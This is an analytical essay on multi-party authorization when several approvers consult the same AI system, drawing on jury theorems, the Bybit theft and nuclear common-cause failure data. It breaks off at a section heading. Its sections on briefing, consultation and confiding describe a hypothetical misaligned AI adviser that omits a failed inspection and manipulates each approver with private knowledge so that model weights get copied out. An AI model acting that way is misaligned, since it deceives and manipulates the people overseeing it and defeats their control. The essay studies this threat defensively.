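# Multi-party authorization when every approver relies on the same AI

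## How multi-party authorization works and what it assumes

Multi-party authorization requires several people to approve an action separately before it goes ahead. Banks use it for large payments, armed forces for firing nuclear weapons, and software companies for changes to their live systems. An AI company might use it for copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The reasoning is that one person is fairly easy to mislead or bribe, but several people are much harder to mislead at once. Approvers can now consult an AI system before they decide, and several of them may consult the same one. The protection that remains in that case depends on what this reasoning assumed.

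On 11 August 2020, for example, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and keep about $894 million of principal inside the bank. Three employees had to handle the payment: a maker, a checker and an approver. According to BTW Media, all three believed that selecting one field in the payment software, labelled PRINCIPAL, would send the principal to an internal account, but the operating instructions called for three fields. The last warning before release left out both the total amount and the fact that the principal would leave the bank, and $893,944,008.52 went out to 315 lender accounts. Citibank sued for the part that lenders would not return. It lost in 2021 but won the appeal a year later, as Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) recounts.

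### The rules and their names

Most multi-party authorization rules have the form k-of-n, meaning that any k of n eligible approvers must consent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes dual authorization, where k is 2, in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). The control reads "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank where each organization lists its own privileged commands or other actions. The accompanying discussion explains that such mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". NIST's glossary entry, *dual authorization*, goes further and requires each person to be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. Someone who approves an action without understanding it would not meet this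 standard. Citibank's approver probably would not have met it either, given what the final warning left out.

People often confuse dual authorization with separation of duties. Dual authorization requires two people to consent to the same step, whereas separation of duties divides a job into steps and assigns them to different people so that nobody can complete the job alone. NIST's example is that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audits of those controls. Usage varies, however, and *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* uses "separation of duty" to mean trusting two people only when they act together, which is dual authorization. Citibank's procedure had elements of both, since three people had different roles in one payment and each could have stopped it.

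### The arithmetic of several consents

Google's security handbook lists several reasons for involving a second person. Some have little to do with probability, such as giving investigators a record of who approved what and assuring customers that no employee can act alone. The main protective reasons are that a second person catches mistakes, and that an attacker must either compromise somebody else as well or construct a change that gets past review. *Multi-party Approval*, from the data company Snowflake, makes the narrower argument that an attacker would have to take over the accounts of several administrators. This is a good argument about stolen passwords, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who deceives the administrators instead of taking over their accounts.

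Suppose k approvers receive a request they ought to refuse, and all of them must consent for it to go through. Each approver has probability p of consenting anyway (a wrongful approval). If one approver's wrongful approval does not change the chance of another's, the probability that all k consent (the joint failure probability) is pᵏ. With p = 0.1 and k = 3, it is 1 in 1,000.

The chance that all three approvers fail equals the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, times the chance that the third fails given that the other two have. This is true whether or not the approvers fail independently. The second and third factors can be written as p, the chance that a single approver fails, only if we assume independence. Without that assumption, they could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

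Philosophers and political scientists have examined this step closely because Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 relies on it. The theorem says that when a group votes on a question with a right answer, and each voter is independent and more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works through the proof and shows that it uses independence when it multiplies the voters' probabilities. If A always does whatever B does, and each is right half the time, then both are right with probability 0.5, rather than the 0.25 that multiplying would give. For two approvers who each fail with probability 0.1, copying of that kind would leave the joint failure probability at 10%, the same as with one approver.

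Another implicit assumption is that p does not change when the organization adds approvers. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will also check a request may check it less carefully.

Even with every premise granted, "adding approvers" can mean two things, and they pull in opposite directions. Raising k makes the rule stricter. Enlarging n while k stays the same gives the requester more people to try. For independent approvers the chance that at least k of n wrongly approve is the sum, over every j from k to n, of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) counts the ways of picking j people out of n. With p = 0.1 this gives:

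| Rule | Chance that a bad request gets through |
|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% |
| 2-of-6 | 11.4% |

A 2-of-5 rule is barely better than a single designated approver, and a 2-of-6 rule is worse. These figures assume that the requester may approach everyone on the list and that a refusal has no consequences. If a single refusal ended the request, the chance of getting two consents from a list of five would fall back to 1%. Organizations have a good reason to enlarge n, because people sleep and go on holiday. NIST also warns about dual authorization where public safety may call for an immediate response. But an organization that lengthens its list of approvers for convenience weakens its oversight, and is wrong to describe the change as more oversight.

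### Three things called independence

When an organization says that its approvers are independent, it usually means that they are separate people in different departments with different keys. An auditor can check this from a staff list, but the list cannot establish the statistical independence that the multiplication requires. Conditional independence is statistical independence given some shared circumstance, such as the request itself or a message that all the approvers received.

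In its catalogue, NIST calls for "redundant and independent" mechanisms for certain software filters, which inspect data as it moves between security domains. It defines independent mechanisms as those with different code bases and different supporting libraries. For dual authorization, NIST specifies two authorized individuals and suggests rotating them, but it has no comparable rule about what the two may share.

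Two approvers can easily be separate people without their errors being statistically independent. Suppose two strangers in different departments read the same report before deciding on a request. One bad request in ten comes with a false report good enough to convince anybody, and the approvers catch every other bad request. Each approver then fails on 10% of bad requests, and so does the pair, whereas multiplying their failure rates would give 1%. Their decisions are still conditionally independent, because both are certain to approve given the false report, so knowing one decision doesn't help predict the other. But this doesn't make the second approver useful, because each one's failure rate given the false report is 1, and so is the product.

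The reverse case is two friends who share an office. On an organization chart they are hardly separate at all. If one telephones the supplier, the other examines the bank records, and neither tells the other what to think, their errors may well be independent, since a lie on the telephone does not alter the records. (They may still have picked up the same bad habits from the same training.)

Over a year of sound and unsound requests, two approvers who do their job well will make closely correlated decisions, because both tend to approve the sound requests and reject the unsound ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain this using jurors. If the first juror is competent, a "guilty" vote makes it more probable that the defendant is guilty, and so more probable that a second competent juror votes the same way. An auditor who finds that two approvers agree on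 nearly everything has therefore learned very little about whether they would fail on the same requests.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's way of sorting such cases starts from the difference between causal dependence, where one opinion affects another, and probabilistic dependence, where opinions merely go together. They then define four kinds of probabilistic independence, according to what one holds fixed:

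- Unconditional independence holds nothing fixed. The competent jurors violate it.
- State-conditional independence holds the right answer fixed. Condorcet's theorem in its usual form relies on it.
- Common-cause-conditional independence holds fixed everything that influenced more than one opinion.
- Problem-conditional independence holds fixed both the right answer and those common causes.

The pᵏ argument requires state-conditional independence. Only a request that deserves refusal can be wrongly approved, so the argument already takes the right answer as fixed. Agreement about sound requests therefore doesn't undermine it, but other shared causes of the approvers' decisions do. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in people when the sun shines. Even if one knows that the defendant is innocent, one juror's "innocent" vote is then evidence of sunshine, and so of how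 the next juror will vote. They prove that state-conditional independence holds if no opinion causes another and the right answer is the only common cause of the opinions. They regard that condition as "quite special and of limited real-world significance". A shared adviser, an AI system that more than one approver relies on for the decision, is another common cause, as the false report was.

Problem-conditional independence is much easier to achieve but less useful, because it allows one to multiply failure rates only within a given problem, and on some problems everyone's failure rate is high. For example, all the witnesses at a trial may lie, or a team of doctors may rely on a pregnancy test that happens to give a false negative. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a jury theorem for this setting. Each voter is right with some probability above one half on easy problems, and wrong with that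 same probability on hard ones. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy. This limit does not apply directly to a k-of-n rule, which is not a majority vote, but extra people still help least where the evidence they share is misleading.

This also partly settles a disagreement that Estlund describes. John Rawls thought it clear that voters who have listened to the same public discussion are not independent. Jeremy Waldron replied that independence suffers only when one voter picks an option just because another did. Waldron seems right if the discussion is held fixed. But across all the ways the discussion could have gone, votes that respond to it are correlated, which is Rawls's point. For approvers, Rawls's view is usually the one that matters, because nobody knows beforehand whether the briefing will be bad.

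Separate evidence can be better than independence because, given the right answer, one person's error can make another's less likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe two agents who each watch one of two suspects in different parts of a town. The suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Suppose they don't meet, but the first agent expects them to because the first suspect went out. The second suspect must then have stayed home, so the second agent correctly expects no meeting.

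Approvals can work the same way. Suppose a payment is good only if the invoice is genuine and the account number is correct, and every bad request has either a fake invoice or a wrong account number, never both, with each fault equally common. One approver checks invoices, the other checks account numbers, and neither makes mistakes. Each will approve half of the bad requests, because the fault is in the part they don't check. Multiplying the two rates would suggest that a quarter of bad requests get through, but none do, because one approver always catches the fault. This is a strong argument for dividing the evidence. The drawback is that neither approver backs up the other, so if the first misses a fake invoice, the payment goes through.

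### Following the same adviser

It would be natural to conclude that approvers who listen to one adviser must lose their independence. Estlund calls the general inference, from a common influence to dependence, a fallacy, and gives a counterexample. An opinion leader, who does not vote, is right 80% of the time. Two voters are each right 60% of the time, and each agrees with the leader 60% of the time. The probabilities in the example, grouped by how many voters are right, are these:

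| | Both voters right | One right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Both voters are wrong with probability 0.16, the product of their individual error rates (0.4 × 0.4), so their errors are independent. Estlund adds that deferring to a better-informed leader will typically make each voter more accurate, and therefore the group as well. An organization whose approvers consult a good AI system could reasonably cite this in its defence.

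The second row of the table, which covers cases where the leader is wrong, is less reassuring. In these cases the two voters always agree, and they are both wrong half the time. Two independent voters with the same error rate would both be wrong only a quarter of the time. The overall figure matches that of independent voters only because, when the leader is right, the voters are both wrong less often than chance would predict. The average may be what matters for an electorate that faces many questions, but only the second row matters to someone who wants one bad request approved and can arrange for the adviser to be wrong about it.

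The counterexample also depends on how the voters defer. If two people always follow a leader who is right 70% of the time, they are both wrong 30% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. Partial deference does not by itself solve the problem. Estlund considers a reader who votes with a newspaper's editorials seven times out of ten but is no better than chance at choosing which ones to follow. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time, the reader is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Two readers like this are both wrong 21% of the time, compared with about 18% under independence. To stay independent while agreeing with the newspaper that often, they would have to be right at least 70% of the time themselves, which would require knowing something about when the newspaper goes wrong. By the same reasoning, an approver who occasionally overrides an AI adviser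 on a hunch adds rather little, while one who knows the subjects on which it is unreliable adds a good deal.

Later work is mostly less optimistic. *Are good leaders truly good* argues that the jury theorem can fail precisely when the leader's opinions are reliable, so good leaders may worsen a group's judgement and bad leaders may improve it. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews an older result by Boland and colleagues, in which a single highly influential source limits a group's accuracy however large the group becomes.

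### Collusion and pressure among approvers

Shared influence is easy to confuse with collusion, in which the approvers know that a request is bad and agree to pass it. NIST suggests rotating the people who hold the duty, which is a sensible remedy for collusion because the conspirators have to win over each newcomer. Rotation doesn't remove the shared influence if the newcomer uses the same AI system.

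Honest approvers can still give in to pressure from other people. Google notes that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request. On a committee, the third member sees two signatures and may reasonably conclude that the first two members probably checked. Braha and de Aguiar distinguish this mutual influence from the effect of a common source. In the cascades they review, each later voter has good reason to set aside private information and follow the earlier votes, so the group can settle on the wrong answer without any deception. In their own model, voters repeatedly copy or oppose one another under the influence of a few committed leaders. They find that this interaction can make the majority less accurate than it would be if voters responded to the leaders alone.

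An organization can relieve much of the pressure by having approvers decide separately and privately. This removes the causal links between their opinions, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem also rules out, but every common cause remains. Citibank's three employees could have made the same mistake even if they had worked in separate buildings. Isolation may even make a shared deception harder to notice, because approvers who never compare what they were told have no chance to learn that they all heard the same story from the same source.

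## How one AI can reach several approvers

Approvers can come to depend on one AI system in at least three ways. The system may brief them all with the same summary. Each approver may consult it with their own questions before deciding. Or they may confide in it over months of everyday use, until it has a record of what each one worries about and whom each one trusts. The approvers share something different in each case, so a precaution that works against one kind of dependence may do nothing against another.

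Suppose a company requires the head of research, the head of security and a lawyer to all approve any copying of a model's weights. An engineer asks to send a copy to a contractor for testing on the contractor's servers. The approvers should refuse because those servers failed a security inspection last month.

### Briefing

The request comes with a sixty-page file, and the company's AI system condenses it to one page for all three approvers. The page leaves out the failed inspection. Each approver still judges the request separately, and may do so well, but none of them can consider an inspection they don't know about. As with the false report that two strangers both read, having a second or third reader doesn't protect against the omission.

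Comparing notes wouldn't help the approvers much, because their notes would match and probably make them more confident. It would help if one of them opened the file, or had heard about the inspection from a colleague and mentioned it. A careless human assistant could do the same damage with a memo, but a company is more likely to have one AI system write all its memos than one person.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 is a documented case of this failure, though the signers relied on a payment screen rather than an AI summary. Bybit kept a store of the currency ether in an offline, or "cold", wallet and used it to top up an online wallet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that at least three signers had to approve each transaction from the cold wallet. They all used Safe{Wallet}, an outside supplier's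 web application, which attackers had altered. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. The attackers took more than $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time.

The rule about the number of signers worked as designed, and the right people gave their consent. The failure was in the screen that showed them all what they were approving. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the attackers compromised it through one developer's computer at the supplier, so they did not have to compromise three people at Bybit. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as saying that all the signers saw the same disguised screen, with the correct address and URL. They would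 have found nothing wrong if they had compared screens by telephone.

The signers had a source of information that did not depend on the false screen. They approved transactions with hardware devices that hold the signing keys, and such a device can display details of what it is about to sign. Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that they signed without verifying the full details there. They would have struggled to use this check. Rivas and colleagues compared how the intended and tampered transactions would have appeared in a typical wallet, and found them easy to confuse because people cannot read the underlying data. The most important difference was a field giving the type of operation, and even that could have passed for normal because Bybit had deliberately made a similar transaction in January. By the standard in NIST's glossary,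 each person must be capable of detecting an incorrect procedure, so Bybit may not have had dual authorization at all for this transaction.

Bybit also had an AI system that screened withdrawals for suspicious patterns, but it did not stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems often look for anomalies, but an attacker who gets in by deception can produce transactions that look normal. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, an internal service that checks each transaction against preset policies, and think it might have prevented the theft. The service would read the transaction itself, so a false display wouldn't affect its check.

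Bybit announced afterwards that outside investigators had found no sign of a compromise in its own infrastructure. All the signers depended on a system that belonged to another company, so an audit of only Bybit's own systems would have missed it. Most organizations that give their approvers an AI assistant will be in the same position, because they get the model from a supplier.

### Consultation

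Suppose the company drops the summary, and each approver instead gets the whole file and asks the AI system about it separately. The head of research asks whether a smaller model would do for the tests, the head of security asks whether the contractor's protections are adequate, and the lawyer asks whether the contract limits what the contractor may do with the weights. They no longer depend on one selection of facts, at least if they read the file, but they share the system's judgement to the extent that each of them relies on it.

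How much this matters depends on whether the system's errors repeat. AI assistants usually generate their answers with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer in one session and a bad one in the next. Suppose all three approvers ask whether the file contains any reason to refuse. If the system misses the reason in 10% of sessions, purely by chance, it will mislead all three on only 0.1% of bad requests. But suppose it always dismisses a failed inspection once the contractor has promised repairs. If 10% of bad requests involve such an inspection, it will mislead all three approvers on all of those. In both cases each approver gets bad advice on 10% of bad requests, so the company cannot tell the two cases apart from one approver's record.

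Asking the AI different questions gives approvers some protection against a blind spot, because not every question touches it. The AI may wrongly reassure the head of security about the servers but give the lawyer a good answer about the contract. That answer doesn't reveal the fault or give the lawyer a reason to refuse, so the request still goes through unless somebody checks the inspection independently of the AI.

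Comparing notes is more useful here than after a shared briefing. If the system told the head of security that the inspection was a minor matter and told the lawyer that it was serious, they have a reason to look further. Matching answers are harder to interpret. People who read the same briefing know they share one source, but after long separate conversations, in their own words and about their own concerns, they may easily mistake three answers from one system for three opinions. Using different models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

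### Confiding

People also tell AI assistants things unrelated to any approval request. Over a year, the head of research has mentioned a fear of missing the launch date, the head of security has complained about being seen as obstructive, and the lawyer has said how much they rely on the head of security's thoroughness. Suppose the assistant remembers all this and is trying to get the weights copied. It tells the head of research that refusing would delay the launch by six weeks. While helping the head of security with an email, it suggests that this request is a good chance to show some flexibility. It reminds the lawyer that the head of security has never let a careless request through.

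All three remarks may be true. Here the approvers share an adviser that has private knowledge of each of them, but their reasons are separate and their facts may be too. To an outsider they would look independent, because three people with different concerns reached the same answer for different reasons.

A misleading summary shared with all the approvers has to persuade every one of them, so a company can defend itself somewhat by choosing approvers who differ in background and temperament. An argument that persuades the lawyer may not persuade the head of security. This defence is weaker when the AI adviser can give each person the argument most likely to work on them. The risk depends on each approver's susceptibility, the chance that they wrongly approve given a particular attempt at influence, and private knowledge may let the adviser raise it for everyone.

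Keeping each user's history separate would limit this but not end it. The assistant could no longer tell the lawyer what the head of security was likely to do, but it could still use what the lawyer had said about trusting the head of security. And if the system has one aim, three separate sessions can push in the same direction without communicating.

If the approvers compared notes frankly, they would probably discover that the assistant had nudged all of them towards approval on grounds that had little to do with the servers. But they would have to reveal what they had confided. The security executive Ori Segal describes a similar obstacle in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 after using a fake job interview to get malicious software onto an engineer's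 computer. Segal points out that employees who suspect such a trick have a personal reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting that they looked for another job. Segal did not know whether that happened at Binance, and recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who come forward. An approver who would have to admit to being afraid of a colleague or a deadline has much the same reason to stay quiet.

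### Mistaken, tampered with, or pursuing its own aim

When the summary omits the failed inspection, the approvers cannot tell from reading it whether the AI system made a mistake, an outsider tampered with the system, or the system left the inspection out to serve its own aim. The cause strongly affects how often they should expect such omissions on the requests that matter most.

A mistaken adviser will overlook real problems in some requests and raise imaginary ones in others, and the imaginary ones mostly waste the company's time. Its mistakes coincide with the most dangerous requests only by chance, unless a requester has learned its blind spots and writes the request to exploit them. In that case, its average accuracy is a poor guide, as it was for Estlund's opinion leader.

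An outsider who tampers with the adviser can choose when it misleads the approvers. Rivas and colleagues report that the altered application at Bybit functioned normally except when Bybit was about to move funds out of its cold wallet. Months of accurate screens were therefore very little evidence that the screen for that transfer was accurate. If the outsider has altered only one installation, a clean copy of the same system would mention the failed inspection when given the same file, and the mismatch would be a warning. This check would not reveal a blind spot that came with the model, because the clean copy would have it too.

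The attackers in the Binance theft hijacked one of the exchange's internal AI tools, but the published accounts don't describe it as a tampered adviser. According to Binance's incident report, as summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers used the tool and a compromised computer on 20 October to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions. An earlier statement, Binance's *Security Incident Update*, likewise refers to an attacker who submitted unauthorized withdrawals. Neither account mentions an approver whom the tool misinformed. The theft does show that outsiders can use a company's own AI tool to attack it, and someone who wanted to mislead approvers might start the same way.

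An AI system that pursues its own aim (a misaligned adviser) needs no outsider's help. Like a tamperer, it could behave well until it chose to act. Every copy may have the same aim, in which case asking a second copy would be no check. It could also combine the channels by leaving the inspection out of the summary and then reassuring anyone who asked about the servers. What approvers confide in the AI matters most with this kind of adviser, because private knowledge about them is of little use to a system with no aim of its own. A mistaken system can still do harm if it tends to agree with whoever is talking to it, because it will encourage three approvers who were already inclined to say yes. The Bybit and Binance thefts provide no evidence about misaligned advisers, since people planned and carried out both.

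### How many people share one assistant

A shared adviser is a practical concern only if the approvers use the same system. For example, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched one AI platform, GenAI.mil, for its whole staff in December 2025. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their daily work, adding that "it should be your teammate", according to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

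Within about two months, the platform had more than a million users, and five of the six military branches had formally made it their preferred AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). In June, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the number of users at 1.5 million out of 3.5 million people, up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

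These numbers are rough, and the two workforce totals differ by half a million. Michael also described the 1.5 million as using AI every day, which is hard to reconcile with the August count unless nearly nine in ten users log in daily. Still, about half the department uses the platform. If users were spread randomly, the August figures would imply that about 18% of three-person panels consisted entirely of users. The true share is probably higher, because people who work together tend to adopt the same tools.

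Until 31 August 2026 the platform offered only Google's Gemini, so all approvers who consulted it used the same family of models. The department then added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Lopez, writing for the department's news service, says staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion". This could help a panel of approvers, but the announcement contains no rule that members should use different models, and they may all prefer the same one. The department also advertises Grok's "reusable playbooks". If an office wrote one playbook for reviewing contracts, every reviewer who used it would inherit its omissions.

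Which models approvers can use is decided centrally. Anthropic's Claude is not on the platform. The company had fallen out with the department over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The directive removed one possible source of a differing opinion from every federal approver at once.

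None of these figures counts approvals. Someone who uses GenAI.mil to tidy up an email counts as a user, and so does an officer who asks it whether to sign a contract. The figures don't show how many approvers consult the platform about a request they are reviewing, how often a whole panel does so, or whether the answers change anyone's decision. They also leave out other AI tools the staff use. The department's versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, so the figures have no direct bearing on the release of nuclear weapons or other classified decisions. They are more relevant to routine spending. A person familiar with how OpenAI's product is used told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and heavy on documents, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting, and contracting in particular involves many signatures.

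To judge the risk to an approval rule, an organization would need to know how often all the approvers required for a request got advice on it from the same AI system. The total number of users is a poor substitute. A department where only a tenth of the staff use AI could still be badly exposed if that tenth included everyone authorized to approve large payments.

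## Common-cause failure in redundant equipment and software

A nuclear plant keeps spare pumps, valves and generators for much the same reason that a bank asks for several signatures. If the spares failed independently, designers could multiply their failure rates to calculate the risk, and make a plant as safe as they liked by adding more spares. Engineers stopped trusting that calculation because spares sometimes failed together. According to *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 US government assessment of accident risk, already treated failures with a single initiating cause separately. The NRC now regards common-cause failures, in which several parts fail because of one shared cause, as a significant reason why safety systems are unavailable.

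Spares still provide some protection, even when they can fail together. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving redundancy full credit makes a plant's owners too optimistic, while giving it no credit leaves them unable to tell which safety investments are worth making. Engineers therefore try to estimate how much protection remains after accounting for common-cause failures.

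### Causes, coupling factors and groups

The NRC describes an emergency diesel generator that failed to start during its monthly test. Workers had painted it just after the previous test, and the paint had bound two rods in the fuel system. Nobody had recently painted the plant's other generator, so one could argue that this was an isolated failure.

The NRC rejects that argument. Staff had not checked that the generator still worked after the painting, although the maintenance procedures required them to. On a different maintenance schedule, workers might have painted both generators before anyone tested either.

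The root cause of a failure is the most basic reason for it, which people would have to correct to prevent a recurrence. Here it was the missing check rather than the paint. The NRC calls a failing at this level the "proximate cause" in its enforcement work. A coupling factor is a feature shared by several parts that lets one cause affect them all, such as the maintenance procedures for both generators. A common-cause group is a set of parts, usually similar, that are likely to fail from the same cause. The two generators formed such a group.

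A shared failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, so an organization can protect itself by removing either. If it removes the coupling factor, it does not have to predict exactly what will go wrong.

One cause can also break different parts in different ways. In an NRC example, poor procedures leave one valve with a wrongly set switch and another with badly installed packing. An inspector who finds the second valve's switch in order has not ruled out a shared cause. Similarly, an AI assistant that gives a lawyer and a head of security different reasons to approve a request is still a shared cause of both approvals.

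For this reason the NRC gives no credit for successful tests of the other parts when it assesses a failure afterwards. Bäckström and colleagues describe monitoring software that does give credit, by dropping the shared cause from the calculation once operators record that the related parts passed a test. The approaches differ partly because the regulator wants to know how much damage a bad maintenance practice could have done, while the operators want to know whether their pumps will work now. A drawback of the regulator's approach is that almost any failure looks shared if one describes its cause broadly enough. The NRC acknowledges that its estimates can be too high or too low in a particular case.

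### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put numbers on shared failure is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable every part in the group, and that the rest happen independently. If each part fails with probability Q, the chance that both parts of a pair fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose two pumps each fail to start 1 time in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together 1 time in a million. With β = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so both fail about 1 time in 10,000, roughly a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent.

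Adding a third identical pump lowers the total by less than 1%, because it turns the square in the second term into a cube but leaves the first term unchanged. Halving β would nearly halve the total. Once shared causes dominate, money is usually better spent on reducing them than on another pump of the same kind.

### The alpha-factor model and the nuclear data

The beta-factor model cannot describe a cause that disables two pumps out of four, because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. The alpha-factor model removes this restriction by counting failure events according to how many parts each one disabled. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the definition for a group of m parts:

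αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events that disabled exactly k parts, so α₂ is the share of events that disabled exactly two. For a pair of pumps, the NRC calculates the chance that both fail as (α₁Q)² + α₂Q, which is the beta-factor formula with α₂ in place of β.

The two parameters differ because α₂ is a share of events and β is a share of one pump's failures. Suppose 98 events each disable one pump of a pair, split equally between them, and 2 events disable both. Then α₂ is 2%, but each pump has failed 51 times, twice from a shared cause, so β is about 4%. Bäckström and colleagues' formula corrects for this difference. The NRC's simpler version is for plants that test their pumps at staggered times.

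The model also gives an estimate of how much one pump's failure raises the chance that the other will fail. If Q is 1 in 1,000 and α₂ is 0.02, the second pump's chance of failure rises from 0.1% to about 2.1% under the NRC's formula once the first has failed from a cause the two could share.

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimated these parameters from the operating records of US reactors. Their general value of α₂ for a pair of parts is 0.02, based on data from 1997 to 2015, and is half the value for 1991 to 2005. The values for particular equipment vary widely:

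| Equipment and failure | α₂ for a pair |
|---|---|
| Normally running motor-driven pumps that fail to start | 0.004 |
| All motor-driven pumps that fail to start | 0.011 |
| Auxiliary feedwater motor-driven pumps that fail to start | 0.037 |
| Service water strainers that clog in extreme conditions | 0.085 |
| Travelling screens that clog in extreme conditions | 0.153 |

The lowest value in the table comes from a group with no shared failures between 2006 and 2020, so it depends heavily on the analysts' general starting value. The highest is for travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. Screens can all clog at once because they take in the same water. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted failures by cause, with starting estimates for environmental causes about two to three times higher than the general ones. Approvers who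 all read the same briefing are more like the screens than the pumps, although the nuclear values cannot be applied to people.

Shared failures at the plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. This makes the parameters harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues think a new method may be necessary. The estimate for all motor-driven pumps that fail to start is based on 15 years of data from the whole US industry, which include only four shared failures and about 340 independent ones. No company will ever have comparable records of its own approvers, so none could estimate their β by counting past failures.

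A more basic problem is that α and β are averages over many causes. The NRC says they are correct only in aggregate. For an attack designed to reach every approver, β may be close to 1.

Engineers prefer to model a known dependence directly. Ma and colleagues distinguish redundant software that fails together from a single digital control system whose failure disables many parts, and they recommend modeling the second kind of dependence explicitly. The same approach suits approvers who rely on one AI adviser. An analyst would estimate how often the adviser's advice about bad requests is misleading, and then how often each approver follows it, instead of combining both in β. Approvers who use separate models of the same lineage are closer to redundant software.

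### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in specifying, designing or writing it. Running three copies of one program therefore gives no protection against those mistakes. N-version programming tries to solve this by having separate teams write different programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and the system usually takes the majority answer. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, expected that teams working independently would be unlikely to make the same errors.

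*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Graduate students and senior undergraduates at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile. Each student worked alone from a short specification that left the choice of method open, tested their own version, and then submitted it to an acceptance check of 200 typical inputs. These inputs differed for each version so that the check would not filter out faults the versions had in common. The researchers then ran every version on one million inputs chosen to represent realistic use.

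In the journal version of the study, published in 1986, 23 of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that six never failed and the worst failed on 0.9% of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict, and on some inputs as many as eight failed together. At the 99% confidence level, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

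Their figures also show that voting still gave substantial protection. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. When three versions voted, a majority failed on about 0.004%, roughly a seventeenth of the single-version rate. Had the failures been independent, the majority would have failed on at most about 0.00015% of inputs, less than a twentieth of the observed rate. A designer who multiplied the failure rates, assuming independence, would therefore have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

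The students had not copied from one another. Some were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, yet every correlated failure involved versions from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults that correlated with those of a student with no such experience.

Nor did the programs need to contain the same mistake. Knight and Leveson were puzzled to find that faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs caused failures on the same inputs. They concluded that the connection was in what each program had to compute for those inputs. Suppose a program must find the circle that passes through three points, and on a few inputs the points lie in a straight line. One author divides by zero, another forgets the case, and a third handles it but makes a rounding error. The mistakes are different, but all three programs fail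 on the same inputs because that part of the problem is hard. (Eckhardt and Lee had already shown mathematically that even a small probability of such coincident failures greatly reduces the benefit of extra versions.)

Many approval decisions probably have hard parts of this kind. Two approvers who have never met may both misread the same ambiguous contract, as may an AI adviser, so removing the shared adviser would not make the approvers' errors independent.

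### The dispute over the experiment

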